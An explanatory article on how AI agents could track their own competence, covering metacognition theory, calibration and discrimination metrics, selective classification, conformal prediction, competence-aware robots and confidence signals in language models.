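# Metacognition in artificial agents: how an AI system could track its own competence across many domains

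## What it means for an agent to know its own competence

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. It involves keeping track of what one knows, how a task is going and how likely one is to get it right, and acting on the result. The American psychologist John Flavell named the subject in the 1970s. A student shows metacognition when she notices that one chapter is harder for her than another, or decides to check an answer before handing it in. For decades the research dealt mainly with people, but since about 2023 a growing number of researchers have studied metacognition in language models, the neural networks that write text by predicting it piece by piece, and in the agents built on them.

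An agent here is a system that chooses actions towards a goal. The agents that matter most at present consist of a model and a harness, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The harness is ordinary program code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls and feeds the results back to it in a loop. Such an agent might be asked to fix a Python bug, then plan an organic synthesis, then reconcile a set of accounts. It will be better at some of these tasks than at others. If it can tell which, it can fix the bug and pass the synthesis to a chemist, but otherwise it may answer all three equally fluently.

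An agent knows its own competence when its estimates of how well it will do match how well it does. Using the word "know" here implies nothing about consciousness. The question is whether an artificial agent can keep an accurate account of what it can and cannot do, over a range of tasks that nobody listed in advance. This goal is older than language models. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that a 2007 book on artificial general intelligence described its subject as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

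### Monitoring and control

Most of the vocabulary comes from two theories in psychology. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) translates both into algorithms. The first, Flavell's 1979 theory, distinguishes metacognitive knowledge from metacognitive experiences. Metacognitive knowledge is a lasting store of beliefs about thinking. Some concern the agent itself ("I misread long tables"), some concern tasks ("this needs a proof, and an estimate won't do") and some concern strategies ("working a small case first usually exposes the mistake"). Metacognitive experiences are passing signals, such as a sense at the outset that the material is too hard or a sense afterwards that the answer is incoherent. When an agent experiences difficulty, it recalls the relevant knowledge and uses it to choose a strategy. It may then add to its store of beliefs or revise it based on the outcome.

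Oh and Gobet point to a gap in Flavell's account. He took the store of knowledge as given and did not specify how a run of failures changes it, or where the record of earlier attempts is kept during the next one. Someone building an agent has to decide both, whereas a theory of human thinking can perhaps omit these details because the brain already handles them.

Writing about memory in 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described metacognition as having two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta-level supervises it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, such as how close the name is to being recalled. Control is the flow of decisions back down, such as whether to keep searching or give up. Only the meta-level has a model of the other level.

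Monitoring and control can fail separately. An agent may correctly predict that it is about to fail and carry on anyway, or it may stop promptly whenever its estimated chance of success is low, even though its estimates are worthless. An ordinary language model also has no separate meta-level, since the same weights produce both its code and its statement that the code is probably right. A harness can supply some of the missing structure, for instance by asking the model for an estimate before each attempt and logging the result.

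Papers on language models use "metacognition" much more loosely than this. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition, and notes that many authors apply the word to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. Others use it for an internal belief that a claim is known, whether or not the claim is true, or for a capacity to change strategy when the constraints of a task change. The survey covers all of these uses. The difference matters for competence because a prompt that tells a model to review its work may well improve the work and still leave the model with no better idea of which tasks it can do. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind stay closer to the psychologists and define metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes together with its ability to monitor and control them. They also list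 it among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

### Competence as a probability

Before asking whether an agent knows its competence, one has to say what there is to know. Competence, from here on, is a probability:

competence = P(success | task, weights, tools, budget, attempt)

An agent's competence at a task is the chance that it succeeds if it tries, given its current weights (the numbers in the model that training sets), its tools, and its budget of time, computation and money. A change in any of these conditions can change that chance.

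An agent's competence at a task is defined only if the task has a test of success. For "Write a good summary", somebody must first decide what counts as good. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that any claim about what a model can do requires the evaluator to specify a way of generating queries and a condition for success on each. They also treat a model that has gone through further training as a new model. On that view, an agent's estimates of its own competence apply only until it is trained further.

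Tools belong in the definition because they change what the agent can do. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the components may not be separable anyway. They concede that, oddly, the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. This is harmless for self-assessment, because an agent deciding whether to take on a long division needs to know how well it will do with its calculator.

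*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability as the probability that a model with given parameters succeeds at a task within a limit on computation, and divides tasks by two thresholds. Below a tiny value ε, success is statistically impossible for that model. Above a value δ, set to exclude lucky guesses, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, results vary a great deal from run to run. An agent could learn once which tasks it can't do and which it can do reliably. Tasks in the middle are more awkward, because a single number has to represent attempts that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

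A language model normally picks each next piece of text by a random draw, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, and results vary more when a task has many steps. Its competence on a fully specified task is therefore a probability of success, which we can estimate by running the task repeatedly. If an agent succeeds in fourteen of twenty runs, the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1. A single failure is weak evidence of incompetence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the same point about test items, where a miss may come from an unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answer. It treats capability as a stable pattern across a group of similar tasks, though choosing the group is a separate problem that gets harder as the agent covers more domains.

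### What counts as trying

The word "attempt" at the end of the definition causes most of the philosophical trouble. It comes from the conditional analysis, an old idea that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to language models.

Harding and Sharadin begin with the account they think most practitioners implicitly hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some choice of prompt and settings. Without the reliability requirement, a program that ignores its input and emits random text would count as able to do everything, because it has some chance of producing any answer. But the account still counts some coincidental successes as abilities. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the correct answer without adding anything. Harding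 and Sharadin also give less artificial cases. The language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset on cause and effect.

Their remedy is to require that the model try. On their analysis, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. This doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions, and they offer a two-part behavioural test for it. The output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to X, and it should stay the same when the input changes in ways that don't. With addition, replacing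 23 by 24 should change the answer, and replacing "what is 23 + 34" by "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model told to output 57 fails the first part. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even when it happens to output 57. Neither part requires a correct answer, so a model can try and fail.

An evaluator then discards every output that was not an attempt and counts successes among the rest. This separates how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries, which a raw score combines. Training on human ratings makes a model less likely to produce hate speech, for example, and Harding and Sharadin argue that in most such cases the model tries less often but would succeed about as often if it tried. A model that refuses a request and a model that cannot fulfil it both score zero on a benchmark, even though they differ in competence.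 A forecast of "I will not do this" can be right about how both models behave but wrong about what one of them can do.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge difficulties with their analysis. A behavioural test cannot distinguish two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. For some abilities, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, in which case the second part of the test cannot be applied. Behaviour never fully determines the best explanation, and they expect that some cases will require examining the model's internal computation.

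The hardest case is a model that never tries. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional even has a definite truth value. Philosophers have known similar counterexamples to defining ability by such a conditional since the 1960s, such as a person who would dance well if she tried but whom nothing could bring to try. One repair also requires that a suitable action be practically available. For a text model, this could mean that it gives a reasonable probability to outputs that would count as the action. This helps, but it again makes ability depend partly on inclination.

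To decide whether to attempt a task, an agent needs to know its probability of success if it tries, which it may not be able to estimate from its record on tasks it chose to attempt. Suppose an agent declines 980 of 1,000 requests, attempts 20 and passes 18. Its success rate on attempted tasks is 90%, but this is poor evidence of how it would have done on the other 980, which it may have declined because they were hard. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

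For a model to have a general ability, Harding and Sharadin require that some favourable conditions exist, but they leave open which ones. An acting agent has to work with the tools and prompt it has. They account for this with "deployment-specific abilities". For example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce forbidden text but lacks that ability as deployed. Competence as defined above is deployment-specific.

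### The archer who chooses her shots

An agent can have a certain probability of success without grasping what that probability is. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher of knowledge, separates the two in *Knowing full well* (2009), where he judges an archer's shot in three ways. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target thanks to the wind.

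Sosa then makes the archer a hunter, who chooses her shots rather than shooting when her turn comes, as she would in a competition. We can therefore also assess whether she chose well, given her skill, the distance and the weather. Sosa calls a shot that shows this good judgement meta-apt. If the hunter judges the risk perfectly but misses, the shot is meta-apt but not apt. She might instead shoot in a storm after drinking. If she is still just sober enough and the wind happens to drop, her skill carries the arrow to the target, and the shot is apt but not meta-apt. In an interview with Marshall, in *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa grants that such a long shot in the dark may show sublime dexterity but still considers it inferior because it was so poorly selected.

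Holding fire is also a performance, with the aim of avoiding failure, and the hunter can do it badly by letting an easy target go. Sosa wanted to explain how suspending judgement can be right or wrong in the same sense as believing, and his account applies to agents with little adjustment. An ordinary benchmark is like an archery competition. It puts every question to the model and counts the correct answers, which measures skill. An agent at work is more like the hunter because it can decline, ask for help or look something up, and its skill at the task does not determine how well it uses those options. A coding agent that passes 30% of its tasks and can identify which 30% has less skill but more self-knowledge than one that passes 90% and has no idea which tasks it fails.

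### Confidence before and after the work

Liu and colleagues distinguish between judgements made before, during and after a task, and the first and last matter most here. In-advance confidence is the agent's stated probability of success before it attempts the task. After-the-fact confidence is its stated probability that work it has already produced is correct.

An agent's confidence before an attempt and its confidence afterwards have different targets. Beforehand, the agent should state its competence at the task, so if it would pass in 70% of runs, it should state 0.7. Afterwards, it should state the probability that this particular piece of work is right, and it may have new evidence from running tests on its code or substituting its solution back into the equation. A well-informed agent might therefore move from 0.7 to 0.98 or to 0.05 without having been wrong at the start. Forecasting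 also requires knowledge of oneself and of the kind of task, whereas checking an answer can draw on ordinary knowledge of the subject, and somebody else could often do it just as well.

An agent can avoid a hopeless attempt only if it judges its confidence before starting. Oh and Gobet criticize the usual designs, in which a model generates an answer and then verifies it, for leaving out this earlier assessment. They cite work in which models that committed early to a poor line of reasoning lost nearly 20% in performance and seldom recovered through later refinement. They propose adding monitoring at the start, but say this is untested.

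### Scoring confidence

Suppose an agent states a confidence p for each of N tasks, and let y be 1 if it succeeds at a task and 0 if it fails. One might want these confidences to have two properties.

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its success rates, so that it passes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. The simplest measure is overconfidence, which is the average stated probability minus the overall success rate. Because overconfidence on some tasks can cancel underconfidence on others, researchers more often report expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is the best score. They sort the tasks into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks.

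Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks the agent passes from those it fails. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the average score over all pairs of one success and one failure, where a pair scores 1 if the success had the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so an agent that halved all of them would keep the same AUROC.

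The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated chance of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and an agent that always states 0.5 gets 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The second term comes from chance and is the same whatever the agent states.

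Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and pass the same seven. Agent A states 0.7 confidence on every task. Agent B states 0.95 on the seven it passes and 0.75 on the three it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.19 |
| ECE (bins of width 0.1) | 0 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | about 0.17 |

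Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. It only needs to know its average success rate. Agent B is more confident on every task it completes than on any task it fails, but it is overconfident by 19 points and gives itself a 75% chance of success on tasks it fails. If it attempted every task that it gave more than a 50% chance, for example, it would attempt all three tasks it fails. So neither good calibration nor good discrimination alone shows that an agent knows its competence.

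B has the better Brier score, which is the lower one. The score adds a penalty for miscalibration to the unavoidable variation in the outcomes, then subtracts a credit for separating the tasks that pass from those that fail. This gives 0 + 0.21 − 0 = 0.21 for A and 0.17 + 0.21 − 0.21 = 0.17 for B. B gets the full credit for separation, but its miscalibration cancels most of it. B's fault is also easier to fix. Anyone with a record of B's results could relabel 0.95 as "will pass" and 0.75 as "will fail", which would reduce its Brier score on these ten tasks to zero. Relabelling can't do this for A, because A gives every task the same forecast.

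ECE depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten tasks in one bin lowers B's error from 0.26 to 0.19. AUROC can partly reflect how good the agent is at the task itself, and Liu and colleagues describe a correction for this from psychology. It divides meta-d′, an estimate of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by d′, an estimate of sensitivity on the task. The ratio measures metacognitive efficiency.

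Ten tasks is also a very small sample. An agent with a true success rate of only 50% would pass seven or more of them about 17% of the time, so A's perfect calibration might be chance. B's perfect ordering is harder to get by chance, because three low ratings placed at random would match the three failures about once in 120 tries.

A deeper problem is that all these scores compare confidence with outcomes, but an agent's competence on a task is its probability of success. Suppose the agents pass each of the ten tasks in 70% of runs. Then A was exactly right about its competence on every task, its Brier score of 0.21 was the best that any forecast could achieve on average, and B's ordering was luck. Suppose instead that seven of the tasks were certain successes and three were certain failures. Then A was right only about the average, and B had found a real difference between the tasks. The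 table is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to run each task many times and compare the stated confidence with the success rate on that task.

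## How systems with one job track their competence

Comparing confidence with results over many repetitions is practical when a system has only one job. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten categories can process thousands of labelled photographs in minutes, and its developers can then see how often it is right at each level of confidence. Statisticians and roboticists have built several methods on this comparison. Some come with proofs, but these rely on conditions that a single job is much more likely to meet than a broad range of tasks.

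### Declining the doubtful cases

A selective classifier answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. El-Yaniv and Wiener described this trade-off in 2010 with a curve of risk against coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two ways to choose a point on the curve: fix the coverage and minimise the error, or fix the error and maximise the coverage. An operator can easily fix the coverage at 80%, for example, by setting the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on held-out data.

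Fixing the error takes more care, because a threshold that gave 1% error on held-out data may just have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for a network that somebody has already trained. Its inputs are the network, a confidence score, a sample of labelled cases, a target error rate and a small number δ, which is the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. It then runs as follows:

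1. Sort the sample by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would have only a probability of δ, divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one threshold.

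The output is a threshold and a limit on the error rate for accepted cases. If the sample and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the true error rate exceeds this limit is less than δ.

For the confidence score, Geifman and El-Yaniv mostly used the largest of the network's outputs, which are positive and sum to one across the categories. The procedure uses only the order of these scores, so they need not be calibrated. Scores that discriminate poorly reduce coverage but don't break the guarantee. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, this score gave 10% error at 60% coverage. Another score, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave over 20% error at the same coverage.

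Their simplest experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Their network misclassified about 6.5% of the images. They set the threshold on about 5,000 held-out images and tested it on another 5,000. With a target of 1% error and δ = 0.001, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 2%, it answered 85%. A similar network for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, could answer only 21% at the same 2% target.

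However, the paper's reported limits look too low. For the 1% target, about 3,900 images from the first sample passed the threshold, with about 31 errors among them. The formula in step 3 gives a limit of roughly 1.5% for these counts, but the paper reports 0.99%. The test error was below 1%, but guaranteeing this with 99.9% confidence would have required a stricter threshold or more images. Such guarantees require a lot of data. Even with no errors and a single threshold fixed in advance, certifying an error rate below 1% at this confidence level requires 688 accepted cases.

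### Answering with a set

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers instead of declining doubtful cases. The set grows when the model is unsure, and it contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, where the operator chooses α. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The usual assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that the new case and the labelled calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order.

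Suppose a model identifies birds from photographs and the operator wants 90% coverage, meaning that the set of species the system lists contains the correct one 90% of the time, so α is 0.1. She takes 19 labelled photographs that the model did not train on and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct species. She multiplies 19 + 1 by 0.9 to get 18 and finds the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the system will list every species to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to reed warbler, 0.30 to marsh warbler and very little to anything else, the system lists both warblers. If it gives 0.93 to robin, the system lists only the robin.

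The guarantee comes from counting. Among 20 exchangeable photographs, the new one's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces longer lists.

The length of the list is therefore a kind of self-assessment, and an operator might let the system act alone whenever the list has one entry. But the 90% applies to all the lists taken together, so the one-entry lists, or the lists for some groups of cases, may be wrong more than 10% of the time. If 80% of the photographs show common birds and 20% show rare ones, coverage of 97.5% on the common birds and 60% on the rare ones still averages 90%. A guarantee for each individual photograph would be better, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free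 Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites work by Vovk, Lei and Wasserman showing that such conditional coverage is impossible for an arbitrary continuous distribution.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. With 19 photographs, her actual coverage will typically be six or seven percentage points above or below 90%, and with 999 it will be off by about one point.

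### Robots that learn how much help they need

A robot takes a sequence of actions, and it usually has more options than answering or declining. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced competence-aware systems, in which the robot chooses a level of autonomy along with each action. The paper's main example has four levels. At level 0 a person performs the action, at level 1 the robot asks for approval first, at level 2 it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 it acts alone.

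The system plans with three models. One describes the environment and how much effort each action takes. Another lists the levels of autonomy and records which are currently permitted in each situation. The third predicts whether the person will approve, refuse or override an action, and how much effort that will take her. The planner looks for the way to reach the goal that takes the least total effort, including hers. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) states formally that the plan may never use a level that is not permitted for that action in that situation. The system can try a new level to gather information, but only after a person has agreed to it.

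Basich and colleagues then define competence as

competence(situation, action) = the level with the lowest expected cost, given how the person really responds

The robot's choices provably converge to the best level in every situation, whatever its initial guesses about the person. This holds if the person's responses are consistent and come from a fixed distribution, the robot keeps meeting every situation, and it can reach the best level through steps the person would permit.

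In one of the paper's simulations, a delivery robot has to cross roads and open doors on a campus. The doors are coloured, but the meaning of each colour varies between buildings, so the robot can learn which doors it may open only from feedback. When it repeated a single delivery, it began by asking for approval on 45.8% of its actions. After 150 deliveries and about 275 feedback signals, it took 87.5% of its actions alone, handed 12.5% to the person and no longer asked for approval. By then it almost always chose the best level of autonomy in the situations it still met, but its accuracy across all situations stayed near 90% because it had stopped visiting the rest. With random deliveries, its accuracy came close to 100% across all situations after about 375 signals and 450 deliveries. These are averages over ten trials. Every experiment in the paper was a simulation, so the results don't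 show how a tired or changeable supervisor would affect the robot's learning.

This definition of competence is quite different from the probability of success. As Basich and colleagues acknowledge, it measures the robot and the person together, so a robot whose supervisor underrates it will settle at a low level however able it is. Competence also depends on what the robot can perceive. In their example, a robot can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and it cannot tell the two kinds apart. Even consistent feedback will look random to it, so it may ask for help at doors it could have opened.

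### Separating the sources of doubt

A robot may doubt that it can finish a job for several reasons, and a single number hides which one applies. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose scoring them separately, in a framework they call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Their example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. The framework has five scores:

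- whether the truck has understood what its supervisor wants
- whether its model of the roads and the gang matches reality
- whether its planning algorithm is good enough for this problem
- whether the plan is likely to lead to an acceptable outcome
- how it has done on similar jobs before

An evaluator sets a standard for each score, such as a delivery deadline. A tighter deadline should lower the outcome score, a cruder map should lower the model score, and giving the planner fewer simulated routes to consider should lower the planning score. More computing time might raise a low planning score, but it won't help much if the map is wrong. An alternative is to list every assumption behind the robot's design and check each one while the robot works. Israelsen and colleagues object that nobody can list them all, and that the checks could take more computation than the original decision.

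Researchers have made more progress on some scores than on others. For the planning score, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) compares the rewards a planner earns in simulation with those a learned model predicts for a trusted planner. For the outcome score, the robot simulates the job many times before it starts. Each outcome that beats the user's standard raises the score, and each one that misses it lowers the score, with larger margins counting for more. The outcome score is a form of in-advance confidence, but it isn't a probability of success, because it depends on the size of these margins as well as on how often the robot meets the standard.

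In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether the outcome score helps people. They had 155 online participants get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, either by steering it or by letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulations. Teams that received these reports failed significantly less often than teams without a report, an effect that Conlon and colleagues call moderate (Cramér's V = 0.22). Participants' trust in the robot did not rise significantly. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent although each participant did several, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. Other participants got reports that the experimenters had chosen at random, and people tended to follow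 the reports whether or not they were accurate. A robot that misjudges its own competence could therefore do worse than one that reports nothing.

A forecast made before a job can also become outdated during it. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), the robot compares its position every second with the positions its simulator predicted. The model score is the simulator's probability of a position at least as unlikely as the one observed. If the score falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the job again and updates its forecast. Over 20 simulated runs in each condition, the score averaged 0.88 when the simulator included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when it left the patch out and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. The robot doesn't update its forecast constantly because a new forecast took 46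 seconds, while the check took about 0.003 seconds. The check can detect unexpected changes only in the quantities the designer chose to monitor, which here were the robot's three coordinates.

### Robots without a fixed repertoire

Newer robots use a language model to turn a spoken or written request into a program, so nobody lists their jobs in advance. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) give such a robot a text file that describes its body, sensors and software, and marks as "unknown" anything the evidence doesn't establish. For example, their simulated robot's file records that a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers reached their positions. It lists whether the robot still holds the object as unknown, because the robot has no sensor that could detect this. Before acting, the model checks the request against the file, as well as a map of the objects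 the robot has seen and the software that is running.

An agent with the file took 50.4 minutes to produce a working program for putting a drink can on a sofa. The same agent without the file had no verified grasp when its 110-minute limit ran out. Each condition was run only once, in simulation. The file describes what the robot is equipped to do, but not how likely it is to succeed. The successful agent grasped the can in only 4 of its 10 attempts.

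When a task is unfamiliar, one option is to use the system's record on a similar task. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people judging whether a robot could put a drink can in a basket saw the robot's own estimate of its chance of success, 60%, and its record of 7 successes in 10 attempts at moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot. That record is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and someone still has to judge whether the two tasks are similar enough for it to apply.

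### Four conditions

The older methods don't have to make that decision because they start from a known list of tasks, while a general agent receives requests that nobody listed in advance. The bird classifier has a fixed list of species, the delivery robot has a set of permitted levels for every action in every situation, and the doughnut truck has a simulator of its own road network.

These methods also need a stable distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume independent draws from one distribution, conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, and Basich and colleagues assume that the supervisor's responses stabilize. A threshold set on last year's photographs loses its guarantee if the camera has since changed. The thesis *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* describes the open world as unconstrained, non-stationary and too complex to model fully. A general agent's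 mix of requests changes with its users, and its abilities change with each update.

Feedback has to arrive while the system it evaluates is still in use. The delivery robot gets a response whenever it asks for approval or acts under supervision, and the navigating robot can check its position every second. The classifier needs thousands of labels before it starts, and more later to reveal any drift in its error rate. An agent that designs a year-long experiment may be replaced before the result is known.

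Finally, tracking competence requires a clear test of success. Someone can check whether a photograph shows a robin, or whether the robot reaches its goal within 60 seconds. Even the delivery robot, which never measures success directly, can count approvals and overrides. Much of what people ask of a general agent, such as advice or a business plan, has no test that they would all accept.

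## Judging a single task: confidence signals in language models

A language model can attach a confidence value to a request that nobody anticipated, so it doesn't need a fixed list of tasks, as the bird classifier and the delivery robot did. Somebody still has to check whether the value matches the results. The table lists the most common ways to get a confidence value. A token is a word or piece of a word, and activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text.

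| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The question and the model's answer | The probability the model gave to that wording | Almost none, but the developer must expose the probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to the same question | The share that agree | One full attempt per sample |
| Semantic entropy | The same answers, grouped by meaning | A number that is zero when all the answers mean the same | The samples, plus the work of comparing them |
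| Verbal estimate | The question, with or without an answer | A percentage, written as text | A few tokens |
| P(True) | The question and a proposed answer | The probability the model gives to "True" | One short extra query |
| P(IK), for "I know" | The question alone | A trained estimate of the chance of a correct answer | Many graded attempts for training, then one reading of the question |
| Linear probe | The model's activations | A score | A few hundred or more graded answers, then almost nothing |

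P(IK), some probes and some verbal estimates are available before the model attempts the task. The other signals require at least one answer, and on a long task, producing that answer may be most of the work.

### The probability of the answer

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If a question has lettered options and the model gives 0.8 to "B", then 0.8 can serve as its confidence in that answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such values are calibrated in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of which had only learned to predict text. The largest were well calibrated on several big collections of multiple-choice questions, including one meant to trip models up. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.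 Across the tasks in one collection, calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy, so a model could be well calibrated on a subject it was bad at.

These results depended on the format, in which the prompt listed all the options and the model answered with a single letter. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the option in full. Open questions are harder still, because the probability of a correct answer is divided among wordings such as "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Each wording can have a low probability even if the model would never name anybody else.

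Kadavath and colleagues then replaced the last option with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell considerably. The 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not improve its performance. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare the candidates, but with "none of the above" it has to judge whether each one is right. An agent with an open-ended task usually has to make the second kind of judgement.

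A model further trained on human ratings looked badly miscalibrated. Such training pushes a model towards whatever earns the most reward, which can make its probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by setting the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.86. They found that the same setting worked on three sets of questions, but warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a single adjustment can't repair.

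### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree. Suppose a model is asked ten times to name the third president of the United States, and it writes "Jefferson" four times, "Thomas Jefferson" three times and "James Monroe" three times. The most common answer has a 40% share if we compare the exact wording, but 70% if we compare the meaning.

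Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and then measures how spread out they are. In its simplest form it is

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. The example gives 0.88 bits, compared with 1.57 bits if every wording counts as a different answer. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero. Usually another model decides which answers mean the same, so its mistakes affect the result. The grouping is easy for names but difficult for essays or long programs.

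Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it in all ten attempts and get a perfect score for agreement. Simhi and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that language models make some false claims with high certainty, across models and tasks. Disagreement is more informative because, if a question has only one correct answer, conflicting answers can't all be right.

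Users who ask only once don't see this disagreement. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes a 2026 test by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, which put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers were mostly right, but when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Full Fact's chief executive said that answers came in the same confident tone whether or not they were correct. Some of the variation may have come from updates or changing search results, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Repeating a task can also take an agent a lot of computation, such as ten hours for ten attempts that take an hour each.

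### Asking the model

The easiest confidence signal to get is a percentage that the model writes on request. This works with any model, even one whose developers keep its token probabilities private. However, the model generates the percentage as it does any other text, and learning to predict text does not specifically teach a model to write a number that matches its own success rate.

An early study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), looked for doubt in the wording of the answers instead of asking for a number. The researchers mixed 1,032 questions that have no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, with 2,337 answerable from Wikipedia. They counted a model as uncertain if part of its reply closely resembled a stock phrase of doubt. The F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flags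 with the share of its flags that are right, was 75% for GPT-4 on a sample of 100 questions. Two human volunteers averaged 85% on 100 questions. But spotting a question that nobody can answer requires little self-knowledge. GPT-4 got only about 43% of the answerable questions right, and it could have shown no doubt about the others without lowering its F1 score.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. After the model answers a question, it is given the question and its answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it then gives to "True". Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words, mathematical word problems and short programs. Without solved examples, the method worked poorly, and values were typically close to 50%. With 20 examples, the values were reasonably calibrated, and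 the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

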